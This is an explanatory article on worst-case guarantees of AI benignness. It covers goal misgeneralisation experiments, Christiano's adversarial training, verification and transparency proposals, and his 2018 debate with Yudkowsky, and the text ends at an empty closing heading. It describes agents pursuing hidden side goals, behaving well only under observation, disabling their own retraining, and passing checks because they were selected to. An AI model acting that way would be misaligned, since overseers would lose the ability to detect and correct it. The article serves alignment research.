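# Can powerful learned AI agents be guaranteed benign in the worst case? The objections and the replies

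## What a worst-case guarantee of benignness is

A worst-case guarantee of benignness is a justified claim that no input in a stated class will ever lead an AI agent to use its abilities against the people it serves, with catastrophic results. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Since 2016, some alignment researchers have hoped to train agents that meet this standard and to know that they have succeeded. Critics doubt that training can produce such an agent, or that anyone could tell if it had.

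The problem arises because engineers train modern agents instead of writing down rules for the agents' behaviour. They set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers so that the network's outputs score better on examples or earn more reward in a simulated world. The resulting function does well on its training inputs, but its behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises, which engineers mostly learn by trying it out. The overseer is the person or system that judges the agent's behaviour and supplies its training signal.

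### Benign and malign failure

An agent is benign if it does not apply its intelligence to ends its overseer would reject. It can still fail through incompetence or confusion, but such a benign failure involves no optimisation against the overseer. In a malign failure, the agent competently pursues an unintended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail either benignly or malignly. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is a benign failure. When they leave the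 view alone and replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent steers skilfully around the obstacles and follows the bot from one wrong sphere to the next. It keeps collecting penalties, although it can observe its past reward. This failure is malign in form, though harmless in a toy world. The follower also ends with a reward far below zero, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1.

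The reward was correct throughout, since the designers rewarded only visiting the spheres in the right order. But following the partner earned the same reward in every training episode, and the trained network behaved in line with that rule.

Ordinary incompetence is easier to deal with than either of these cases. A half-trained agent bumps into walls on its practice courses, so the weakness shows in its training score and more training usually fixes it. The upside-down agent is also incompetent, but its weakness stays hidden until the world changes. Malign failure requires the agent's skill to be intact. Shah and colleagues therefore count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour there fits some other goal instead. A goal here is a description of behaviour, and the network need not represent it internally or want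 anything.

A benign agent can still be dangerous. If it is confused while in charge of a chemical plant, it could kill people, and an attacker who exploits the confusion could do worse. Those who pursue worst-case training consider such failures serious but do not try to rule them all out. They see them as similar to human error or software vulnerabilities, which create danger without systematically pushing the world towards a goal of the machine's own. The guarantee they seek covers only malign failure, and much of their optimism depends on that restriction.

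The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. In *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) defines a benign agent as one that optimises in accordance with our preferences, but concedes that the concept appears slippery. Suppose an agent predicts what its overseer wants and then searches every available plan for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour plans that exploit the error, and an honest mistake about preferences will result in a capable optimiser working against the overseer. Christiano proposes aiming for corrigibility, meaning that the agent helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that an agent needs only a rough model of a person to predict that the person wants the off switch to work and does not want to be lied to. This makes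 corrigibility easier to achieve, but it does not settle how badly an agent can misread its overseer and still count as benign.

### Average case and worst case

Standard machine learning aims at good average performance. Write f for the agent, x for an input, D for the distribution from which inputs come, and L for a loss that measures how bad the agent's output is. The average-case aim is to choose f so as to minimise

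E[ L(x, f(x)) ], with x drawn from D.

For the worst case, replace the distribution by a class of inputs X and the loss by a measure of harm h. The aim is then to keep

max h(x, f(x)), over all x in X,

below the level that counts as a catastrophe. The average weights each input by how often it occurs. The maximum ignores frequency, and one bad input in X is enough to break the guarantee.

An agent can do very well on the first measure and fail the second. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, and the agent behaves perfectly except on one input in a million, where it does the worst thing possible. Its expected loss is 0.000001, which few training runs could distinguish from zero, let alone correct. Raising the penalty for the rare disaster does not help much, because the training procedure estimates the average loss from samples, and even a huge penalty has no effect on the estimate until the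 bad input is sampled.

For many purposes, good average performance is enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, a later essay, Christiano considers a world in which no single action of an AI system matters much. Developers can then keep collecting data on the decisions the system actually faces and retrain it on its errors before anything irreversible happens. This is a strong assumption because it requires, for example, that no AI system anywhere can quickly corrupt its own training process or seize resources from people.

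The assumption fails when there is a catastrophe, an action so harmful that the training process cannot correct it afterwards. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this in a small simulation where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster the more of them remain. The agent learns as it acts, and nobody resets the environment. As its skill grows, it cuts down every tree in most copies of the simulation, and reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually a few trees return and the agent learns to chop sustainably. In a variant, trees cannot grow back once all of them are gone. The agent again cuts down every tree, but now it has no chance to learn from the mistake.

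### What has to be fixed before "guarantee" means anything

A claim of the form "this agent will never cause a catastrophe" is empty until somebody states four things.

A worst-case guarantee covers a class of inputs, which could be every possible image of a certain size, every text up to a certain length, or every situation the real world might plausibly produce. A wide class makes the guarantee harder to get but more valuable, because a narrow class may leave out the situation that matters.

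Catastrophe has to be defined in terms of the agent's own decisions. If only outcomes count and the environment may do anything at all, no agent can pass, because some environments produce the terrible outcome whatever the agent does. Under one workable definition, a transcript (the full record of what the agent observed and did) is catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrously bad decision in response to observations that it could fairly have been expected to handle. A self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian meets that definition, but a car that a bridge collapses on does not. A guarantee of benignness is narrower still, covering only catastrophes that come from malign failure.

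Someone also has to judge whether an action is catastrophic. A human tester can recognise the speeding car, but a more capable agent might take a ruinous step that looks inoffensive to a human. The judge therefore has to be more competent than the agent, perhaps a person working with AI assistants, and needs enough insight into the agent's reasoning to see what an action is for. Alignment researchers call the task of supplying that insight informed oversight. The guarantee covers only actions that this judge would recognise as catastrophic. The judge also has to assess the agent's actions before deployment, since a deployed agent often acts too fast for anyone to review each step.

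The last item is the permitted probability of failure. Many agents choose their outputs partly at random, so an absolute "never" may be out of reach even for a good one. Let C equal 1 when the judge would call the result a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A usable guarantee then has the form

Pr[ C(x, f(x)) = 1 ] ≤ δ, for every x in X,

where δ is a very small number. If δ is one in a trillion and the agent takes a billion decisions, the chance of even one catastrophe is at most one in a thousand. The bound has to hold for each input separately. A low failure rate averaged over inputs is a weaker promise, since it permits an agent that fails every time on a few of them.

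### What a million clean tests establish

The obvious way to gain confidence in an agent is to test it many times. Suppose a developer runs a million tests, each on an input drawn independently from the same distribution, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000. The largest p for which that chance is at least 5 per cent is about 3 divided by the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and here it gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million.

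An upper bound of three failures per million decisions is good enough for a spelling checker. But a widely deployed agent may make a billion decisions, and the bound allows about 3,000 failures among them. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't establish that from the tests. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion decisions, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

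The argument's other weakness is that the bound applies only if deployment resembles testing, and more tests cannot fix this. If the sphere-visiting agent passed a million tests, all with an expert as its partner, that would bound its failure rate with experts but not with the anti-expert, with whom it reliably goes wrong. Di Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern in agents trained on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies to a coin, which in training always lies at the far end. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent often misses it and runs skilfully to the end of the level. Tests on ordinary levels could not have exposed this, because on those levels an agent that runs to the end also gets the coin.

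Both groups could reduce such failures by changing the training. The CoinRun agents went wrong less often when the experimenters placed the coin at random in a larger share of training levels. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples and dodge monsters in episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. But the researchers knew which condition to change. A developer who wants a worst-case guarantee has to deal with conditions that nobody has thought of, so the proposals go beyond plain testing to adversarial training, transparency and verification.

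### Amplification and distillation

All of this presupposes an overseer more competent than the agent, which is hard to arrange once agents outperform people. Amplification is a proposal for providing such an overseer by building a more capable system from many calls to a weaker agent, usually with a human directing them. Suppose an assistant can reliably answer questions about a single page, and a lawyer wants to know whether a 300-page contract contradicts itself. She has the assistant summarise every page, asks it which summaries touch on the same obligation, and has it compare those passages two at a time. Together they can answer a question the assistant couldn't answer alone, but the process is slow and takes thousands of calls. Distillation then trains one fast model to reproduce what the slow combination does, so the new model can answer questions about whole contracts in one step.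 The lawyer can direct many copies of the new model through a company's entire archive, and the cycle starts again. In each round, the slow combination oversees the next fast model. Every model has to remain benign for the next overseer to be trustworthy, and a small chance of failure in each round can accumulate over many rounds.

### Existing, being findable and being certifiable

People arguing about worst-case guarantees often conflate three claims: that no benign agent with the required ability exists, that training cannot find one, and that nobody can know that a given agent is benign.

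Chess illustrates the difference between proving that a strategy with a worst-case guarantee exists, having such a strategy, and confirming that one has it. It is possible to prove that either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw. So at least one side has a strategy that never loses, whatever the opponent plays, which is a worst-case condition over an enormous class of inputs. The proof doesn't show what that strategy is. One of today's chess programs might already play it from the opening position, but nobody could confirm this by checking every possible game, because there are far too many.

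For AI agents, existence is the least disputed of the three. A program that does nothing is benign, so the question is whether an agent can be benign and also as useful as those developers would otherwise build. Few of the critics deny that some setting of a network's parameters could achieve both. Finding that setting is harder, because a perfect score in training does not single it out. Shah and colleagues explain that, in general, two settings can perform equally well on all the training data and differ on later inputs. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's tendencies and on chance, including the random numbers it starts from.

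Developers might find a benign agent and still be unable to certify that it is benign. Christiano allowed for this in 2017 when, writing about corrigibility, he judged that researchers could already write code "reasonably likely to solve the problem (though not knowably)". He granted that an agent that has learned to be corrigible can still suffer failures of robustness. A reliable certificate would also help with the search, because developers could train many candidates and discard those that failed the check, provided that benign candidates turned up often enough to make this practical.

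Most of the objections since 2016 concern finding benign agents and certifying that they are benign. An argument that certification is impossible matters to the decision to deploy an agent, because people have to make that decision based on what they can know about the agent beforehand. It does not show that any particular agent is malign.

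## 2016 to 2018: the proposal to train for the worst case

Paul Christiano made the case for worst-case training in two essays. *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), first posted in May 2016, states the goal as a precise learning problem. His February 2018 essay on techniques for optimising worst-case performance discusses the methods that might solve the problem and the weaknesses of each.

Christiano was far from certain of success. Prosaic alignment means aligning AI systems built with roughly today's machine learning methods, and he called the difficulty of the worst case one of the most likely reasons it might be impossible, at least if the facts about real systems also turned out to be unlucky. He thought a negative answer would be useful too, because people might agree to treat a line of AI research with care if someone could show that it had no hope of producing benign agents.

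### A learning problem with an oracle

In Christiano's 2016 model, an agent A goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, A's developers can consult an oracle that labels any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle accepts invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before A has acted in the world. Once A is acting for real, the oracle is no longer available, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. The quality of a training method depends on the probability of such a failure and the total reward if none occurs.

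Training by reward normally aims to match the best policy in some class, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The target here is slightly weaker, because A only has to match the best of those policies that never make a catastrophic decision. One assumption of the model is that some policies avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah, later lead author on the sphere-visiting study, called this assumption somewhat strong, because it fails when only outcomes count and the environment is unrestricted.

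With unlimited computing power, the learning problem is easy. Before each real episode, the developers run A in every possible environment. If any run is catastrophic, they add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. Christiano notes that this loop must end if A is a competent learner, because the number of corrections is at most the time A needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But the search takes exponential time. If A receives one yes-or-no observation at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100 possible sequences of observations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

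Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a game. A second model, B, plays the environment and chooses what A observes, while A chooses its own actions. B wins if the oracle calls the resulting transcript catastrophic. The transcript goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1, and the count of B's losses in a row resets to zero. When B loses, it gets −1. Once B has lost a fixed number of games in a row, A moves on to a real episode. The hope is that if B cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either, though Christiano did not think adversarial training could work on its own.

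Shah at first doubted that developers needed to train against catastrophes, since even a modestly capable corrigible agent would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, replied that developers need such training to get a corrigible agent in the first place. Without it, an agent could look corrigible on every training input and still pursue an unintended goal after deployment. Shah agreed, and in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019) he concluded that the aim was to avoid catastrophic failures of corrigibility, not all catastrophes.

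### Failures that the adversary never reaches

By 2018 Christiano had come to think that his colleagues were pessimistic about reliability partly because they were imagining a model much smarter than its overseer. If amplification could keep the overseer smarter than the model, the overseer could plausibly recognise a malign failure when shown one, perhaps with help from informed oversight. The task would then be to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

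Adversarial training is the most direct way to look for such a model, but its basic problem is that the adversary will probably miss something. Christiano supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A developer who searches for a year, or about 32 million seconds, would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only ten more. If the developer deploys a million copies of the agent, and each encounters failures at the same rate as the search did, together they would encounter 44 failures within a year, including 20 that the one-year search missed.

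Christiano chose the doubling as an illustration and offered no measurements for it. His conclusion requires only that new kinds of failure keep turning up as the search continues, and that the agent faces far more situations in the world than it did in the search. The conclusion would be wrong if the failures ran out early, or if fixing the first few dozen taught the agent something general that removed the rest. A developer would struggle to tell which of these cases applied. In the example, the search turns up no failures for more than six months after the 24th, and someone who stopped during that time could easily believe that none remained.

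Most of Christiano's remedies make the adversary's job easier. Researchers could use interpretability to point the adversary towards likely failures, strengthen it through amplification, or simplify the agent's inputs so that the adversary can fake them more convincingly. They could also count the adversary as successful if it gets the agent to think in a way that might lead to catastrophe in some other situation. More radically, they could let the adversary alter part of the agent's internal computation directly. The adversary would need enough control to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that it could make any agent fail. Christiano later developed the general idea into relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a dangerous input. He also expected practical trouble, such as training that converges slowly or never, but thought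 this much less likely to be fatal.

Shah found it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every failure, but he thought it very hard to do so knowably, meaning with a strong argument that the adversary would find them all. Christiano's replies did not address this point, and using a stronger adversary would not resolve it. A stronger adversary might reach the 34th failure instead of the 24th, but it too would then stop finding failures, and the developer would again have to guess why. To answer Shah, developers need a reason to believe that the search covers everything that could happen.

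### Verification without a specification

Verification aims to certify that no input makes the system behave badly. Christiano thought that it is extremely hard to prove anything about a large network that computes something interesting, and that it is unclear what developers should try to prove. Engineers can specify precisely that a tiny change to every pixel must never change an image classifier's label, but nobody knows how to specify as precisely that an agent must never work against its overseer.

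On the difficulty of the proofs, he replied that developers can train the network to be easier to verify, and that they may only need to certify an "easy" property that the network satisfies with room to spare. The missing specification seemed to him a worse problem, and at first sight an "unfixable deal-breaker". He offered three ways around it but thought none of them was satisfactory by itself.

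One option is to use the overseer as the specification. The overseer is a physical process, perhaps a person at a desk, so a proof about it requires a model of that process, and someone has to make sure the model is right. This problem is slightly easier than the original one. Nobody needs to run the overseer model after deployment, so developers can make it very slow in exchange for reliability. Verification would then transfer that reliability to a fast model.

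Amplification could let developers repeat this verification for a series of agents. Suppose they have a trusted model of some process H, such as a person answering simple questions. The amplified overseer consists of many calls to H, so they can build a trusted model of it from many calls to the trusted model of H. They verify the next agent against this new model, amplify the verified agent, and repeat. If the first model is wrong, the error carries through to every later verification. Christiano suggested that the first step might be manageable if H dealt only with a narrow range of questions, if the model was weak, or if developers replaced the human with a simple and explicit core of reasoning. He considered each of these plausible but did not develop them.

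His remaining proposal does without a specification and borrows from optimisation theory, where a search problem often comes with a partner called its dual. The adversary searches for an input that causes a catastrophe. The dual problem is to prove that no such input exists. The crudest proof is a list of every input with confirmation that the agent handles it well, and this list is exponentially long, just as the adversary's search is exponentially hard. A shorter proof becomes possible if the adversary gets some extra moves that no real input could produce. Let X be the real inputs, and let Z contain everything they can produce inside the network plus these extra moves. Then

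max h over X ≤ max h over Z,

where h again measures harm. If even the stronger adversary cannot reach the level of a catastrophe, no real input can. And the larger search may be far easier to settle, because the extra moves remove awkward constraints.

Suppose a toy network takes an input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The harm is the sum of the two outputs. For any real x at most one unit is active, so the harm never exceeds 1. If the adversary can instead set each unit separately to any value between 0 and 1, the harm can reach 2 but no more, and two range checks establish this without examining any value of x. If catastrophe begins at 3, this method proves the network safe. If it begins at 1.5, the network is still safe, but the method cannot prove it, because the stronger adversary can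 reach 2 by switching on both units at once. Such a loose bound is good enough when there is the room to spare that Christiano asked for.

Different kinds of proof correspond to different extra moves for the adversary. In certain linear programming proofs, for example, the adversary attacks an extrapolation of the network instead of the network itself. Christiano proposed to keep the strengthened adversary and drop the formal property. Developers would start with a catastrophe-checker, extend it to judge the adversary's extra moves, and try to build an adversary that beats it. He acknowledged that the dual would no longer be a traditional certificate and would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" instead. Shah wrote that he did not understand the specific method Christiano seemed to have in mind. It is unclear how the extended checker would work. An overseer can read a transcript and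 recognise a disaster, but if the adversary sets the network's internal values to a combination that no real input produces, there may be no meaningful transcript to read.

### What verification would cost

Shah also thought that without a specification, verification could work only if developers combined it with other methods. He thought that passing guarantees from one model to the next could work in principle but would take a lot of resources. Verification methods usually rely on querying the specification quickly and as often as needed, but here every query goes to an overseer that takes a lot of resources to consult. He added that few researchers had studied this setting, so large improvements were likely.

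Christiano replied that the specification would take only somewhat more compute to run than the agent, which should make verification only somewhat more compute-intensive. If one query to the specification takes k times as much compute as one query to the agent, checking an input takes as much compute as 1 + k agent queries. This is tolerable when k is modest, but an amplified overseer may make thousands of calls to a model nearly as large as the agent, which would put k in the thousands.

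Shah's intuition was also that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio grows with the complexity of the environment. He granted that this intuition is weaker when the training data are broad enough to cover everything the environment can do, mostly because training then takes far more resources.

Christiano doubted that this held in general. He thought verification might take little extra work if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. A property is easy if, for example, a network with random parameters already has it, or if every network is close to one that does. A task is hard if learning it uses almost all of the network's capacity. Shah accepted that the number of queries was therefore not a clear obstacle.

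This answers the claim that verification must be impractical, but it leaves open whether benignness is one of the properties that are practical to verify. A random network is benign because it cannot competently pursue any goal. It is much harder to say whether every capable agent has a benign close neighbour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent alignment theorist, had already objected in 2018 that training for a property tends to produce something that only mostly conforms to it. Shah later became more hopeful about this part of the problem. His *AI Alignment 2018–19 Review* says that corrigibility seems particularly easy to verify, because conceptually it does not depend on the agent's domain. Robustness to arbitrary mistakes seemed too much to ask, as humans do not achieve it either.

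The exchange did not resolve another part of Shah's objection. The overseer can judge only a limited number of inputs, so something has to extend its verdicts to the rest. A learned model of the overseer could do this, but it would need its own worst-case guarantee. Christiano's chain of trusted models reduces the problem to guaranteeing the first model, which developers might be able to check thoroughly if its set of questions is small enough.

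### Looking inside the agent

With transparency, developers can get evidence from a network's computation as well as its outputs. Christiano illustrated the advantage with a story he admitted was exotic and somewhat implausible. Aliens breed humans to be mathematicians, take some of them out of their world and train them on alien problems. After a few generations of selection, every remaining human solves whatever problem the aliens set, and behavioural tests suggest they always will. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

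He then gave a reason to think that malign failures are easier to detect this way than benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligence, and a network trained by gradient descent becomes intelligent only through repeated adjustments to its parameters that improve its performance on the training data. A part of the network that does nothing on those data cannot have become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use parts that are already active during training but would behave badly under different conditions. Christiano thought that in some sense the network must also be testing for those conditions during training. If so, researchers can study what the network does on the training data instead of analysing its behaviour on every conceivable input. He warned that the discussion was extremely subtle and would be easy to get wrong without more precision.

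Shah first took this to mean that the agent would not generalise well beyond its training data, an assumption he sympathised with but did not trust for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said an intelligent part of the network can keep working in new situations, but it must have done something in training to become intelligent. Shah said this made sense.

The claim about machinery fits the CoinRun agent, which kept the skills it had practised and used them to run past the coin. The claim about testing for conditions fits less well, because an agent that runs to the right has no need to check whether the coin has moved. Researchers who looked for such a check might find nothing, and to predict the failure they would have to notice that the coin had little effect on where the agent went. So Christiano's argument narrows where to look but doesn't ensure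 that researchers will recognise what they find. Shah's main objection therefore still holds. Transparency adds safety but gives no guarantee, because probably nothing can ensure that the tools reveal every way of failing in a form people understand. Amplification might help with understanding, since Christiano hoped that an amplified overseer would stay ahead of the models it examined.

### Training away the visible failures

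Researchers who discover a possible failure inside a network can use adversarial training to fix it. They construct examples in which the failure would occur and train the network on them. Christiano warned that many rounds of this might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they cannot.

Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate agents, 100 of which would fail malignly in some situation, and a transparency tool that recognises 90 of those 100. Discarding the 90 reduces the share of malign agents from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the tool cannot recognise any of the ten that remain, so running it again provides no further reassurance. If the developers then produce new candidates by modifying the survivors and filter them with the same tool, they will keep favouring whatever it misses. After enough rounds, agents may pass because they were selected for passing,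 whether or not they are benign.

Christiano would use transparency in this way only if he had a great deal of faith in the method. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their worst-case guarantees should treat even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. That advice is in tension with his proposal to guide the adversary by interpretability, because training away each failure found with interpretability tools puts the same pressure on those tools. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, plans to train a model until an estimate of its catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small, which requires an estimator that is robust to adversarial pressure.

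## 2018: is certifying an agent as hard as aligning it?

Adversarial training, transparency and verification all depend on a checker, a person or system that can tell a dangerous agent from a safe one. In 2018 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment theory group, argued that such a checker would be about as hard to build as a safe agent. In May he published a critique of Christiano's amplification scheme, with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs, and in July he added a long comment on Alex Zhu's FAQ about Christiano's research agenda. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding, and he urged funders to give Christiano as much money as he could use. But he thought the scheme could yield an aligned and powerful AI only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence.

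### X and only X

Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can run the program on scrambled cubes, check whether it solves them, count the moves, and turn those measurements into a training loss. The program could pass all these tests even if it also used the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called the problem of getting a system to do its task, X, and nothing else on the side the X-and-only-X problem.

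Yudkowsky argued that developers can train for X because they can measure it in the output. But for a system to be safe, they also need the optimisation behind that output to have aimed only at X. They cannot tell this from the output, since the possible side aims are endless and some are subtle. So developers can write a simple loss function for X but not for X-and-only-X. A careless team can plug in its test for X and start training, while a careful team first has to solve new basic problems. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that this whole class of added difficulties would take the careful team about two extra years, though he did not think the problems unsolvable.

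Nobody can test the program on all of the cube's roughly 43 quintillion positions, so testing does not fully establish X either. But a user can apply the program's moves to a simulated cube and reject any answer that leaves it unsolved, which makes even an unreliable solver safe to use. The user can't filter for Y this way, because the signal goes out while the program runs. Someone who suspects radio signals can put a receiver next to the computer, but it is hard to test for side aims that nobody has thought of.

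Christiano accepted the problem but described it differently. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, optimises the agent only for some objective X. The resulting agent may itself be optimising for a different objective, Y, and its actions then serve both. On this view, the problem lies in the agent's own reasoning, where an overseer might find it.

He proposed to look for it in two steps. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer would work out whether the agent chose an action partly for a bad side effect. For this, developers might train a second model that shares the agent's parameters and produces explanations. In the cube example, the overseer would ask what each use of memory contributes to solving the cube. The second step is reliability, for which he looked to the worst-case methods in his February essay.

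Yudkowsky proposed another solution, which was to imitate a trustworthy person exactly. The imitation would have that person's properties and no others, so it would have no hidden Y. Christiano agreed but thought exact imitation implausible and did not rely on it, so his approach needed both informed oversight and reliability. If someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he wrote, "then I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed". He considered both hard but did not yet see a reason to be very pessimistic about either. He also thought that X-and-only-X would be just as serious a problem for rival approaches to alignment.

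The two men agreed that a human inspector is not enough, but Yudkowsky doubted that amplification could produce a smarter overseer that was still aligned.

### Squiggles

In his July comment, Yudkowsky accused Christiano of repeatedly reasoning that developers "train for X and get X". Yudkowsky thought they would instead get a function that mostly conforms to X but departs from it in odd places, which he called squiggles. His evidence was adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary but that a network gets badly wrong. He did not expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove the squiggles. He also pointed to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures with many other desires.

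Rare departures matter because a capable system searches through so many plans. Suppose one plan in a billion falls on a squiggle that makes a terrible plan look excellent. A developer who tests a million random plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. A system that searches a trillion plans for the best will come across about a thousand, and it will tend to pick one of them because they look excellent. Yudkowsky concluded that developers cannot assume a loss function that targets X will produce robust X once the system is optimising hard. In the worst case, a squiggle could grow into a "daemon", an optimiser inside the network with goals of its own.

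Yudkowsky supported this with the history of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data while another learns to spot fakes. He thought that if training hit its targets as precisely as Christiano needed, these networks would have worked more or less at once and become very stable within six months. Christiano replied that they did work on the first try. Ian Goodfellow, their inventor, has said that he had them running the night he thought of them. They were unstable afterwards, but in about the ways one would expect from theory. The analogy doesn't help either side much, because a method can work on the first try and still take years to become dependable enough for a worst-case guarantee.

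Christiano also said he did not really know what "squiggles" meant. A model can do badly on inputs unlike its training data, but developers can retrain it on those inputs, including the strange ones its own searches generate. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving an online regret bound. Such a bound limits how much worse, in total, a learner that keeps training as its inputs change can do than a good fixed rule.

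Suppose the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of decisions. An agent then makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million decisions and about 32,000 in its first billion. The error rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 32,000, which is fine if every mistake does little harm. But one of those 32,000 mistakes might be to disable the process that was supposed to retrain the agent. Retraining does not solve the problem of preventing such a mistake, which Christiano regarded as the harder problem.

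### A wide margin in place of an exact fit

He answered that the agent only needs to avoid catastrophe, in the laboratory as well as after deployment, rather than match the intended behaviour exactly. Developers can leave a very wide margin around catastrophic actions and train the agent to be conservative about anything irreversibly destructive. Many models might satisfy this "easy" property on every input, and developers could then use training to find one among them that performs well.

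Suppose that, on the harm measure h, catastrophe begins at 10 and useful work never requires more than 2. If developers train the agent to stay below 2 and a squiggle takes it to 3, they lose some performance but not the guarantee. The margin protects against small departures, but it protects less well against a departure in which the agent skilfully pursues something else, because a skilled agent can reach 10. An argument from margins therefore needs some reason to think that departures raise h only slightly, however small they look in terms of inputs.

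Christiano hoped that doing the task while leaving the margin would not be much harder for a model than doing the task alone, and that developers could distinguish models that always leave the margin from models that would sometimes fail catastrophically. The second hope still requires someone to build a checker to certify models, although a wide margin allows the checker to be less precise.

Yudkowsky's views on corrigibility cast doubt on the first part. He agreed that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values as a whole. But he called deference "anti-natural", meaning that almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it as the thinker becomes smarter. He compared it to a superintelligence that permanently believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 times 17) but is otherwise sane. Such a mind could exist, but people would be very unlikely to produce it by labelling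 the answers that would be correct if 51 were prime. As its reasoning improved, the system would keep finding reasons to drop the belief.

The comparison is strongest against an agent that must defer to people on everything. Christiano's margin requires only that the agent refrain from actions aimed at breaking its own training. But an agent with some other goal would often benefit from those actions, and a smarter agent would notice more of them. Neither man had evidence about how well such a trained disposition would last as an agent became more capable. Yudkowsky argued from the structure of rational thought, and Christiano from the number of models that might have the property.

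### If someone can check it, can they build it?

Christiano hoped that overseers could judge an agent's thinking in small steps, each simple enough to inspect. Yudkowsky claimed this problem was "literally isomorphic" to building an aligned AI.

1. To rely on inspection, an overseer must recognise properties of individual steps that add up to intelligence, corrigibility and alignment in the whole.
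2. Much of intelligence does not appear in words. A person who can talk about the board game Go but cannot learn from playing it is not fully intelligent, so the overseer must also be able to judge a step such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go".
3. Anyone who knows which properties of such steps add up to aligned intelligence can build a system directly out of steps that have them.

He concluded that inspecting steps saves no work. He wrote that engineers who want an aeroplane do not build birds and then combine them into ever larger platforms, and that they either understand aerodynamics well enough to build the aeroplane or do not. He considered this a weaker crux than squiggles or the unnaturalness of deference.

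An obvious objection to the third premise comes from computer science, where many solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, nobody has a practical way to factor a 600-digit product of two large primes on an ordinary computer, but a computer given the primes can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. So being able to recognise a solution does not, in general, mean being able to construct one.

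A reliable checker helps developers build benign agents, provided that benign candidates are common or that the checker stays reliable when developers train against its verdicts. Christiano could accept Yudkowsky's third premise in that form, since he planned to build agents with the help of a checker. The premise counts against him only if it means that building a checker is at least as hard as fully understanding aligned intelligence.

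The comparison with factoring breaks down when the claim is that an agent never fails, because no single example can prove it. Someone can prove that a number has a factor by producing the factor, and can show that an agent fails on some input by producing the input and letting a competent judge look at the result. Certifying that an agent is benign is therefore generally harder than showing that it isn't, and theorems published since 2021 make parts of this precise. Certification becomes easier if the agent comes with an argument for its own safety. Software engineers sometimes write a formal proof alongside a program, and a simple tool can check the proof even when it took far more work to write than the program. Training an agent by gradient descent does not produce such a proof.

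The first premise also requires more of the checker than Christiano did. His argument depended on the absence of what he called problematic optimisation. The overseer does not have to confirm that the agent's values are right in every respect, or recognise what makes the steps intelligent, since developers can measure competence with ordinary tests. A checker for problematic optimisation would need access to all the relevant computation, including the parts that never appear in words. It would have to work out what a piece of computation is for and whether the overseer would reject that purpose, and it would need some reason to believe it had missed nothing.

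This is a lot of knowledge, though it may be less than a builder needs. An engineer who knows no aerodynamics can build an airport scanner that detects explosives, because explosives differ measurably from clothes and books. In 2018 nobody knew whether optimisation for a bad end differs from other computation in a similarly measurable way. If it does, checking could be much easier than building. But if a checker has to understand everything the agent is doing to recognise such optimisation, Yudkowsky's equivalence is close to true.

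### How good does the checker have to be?

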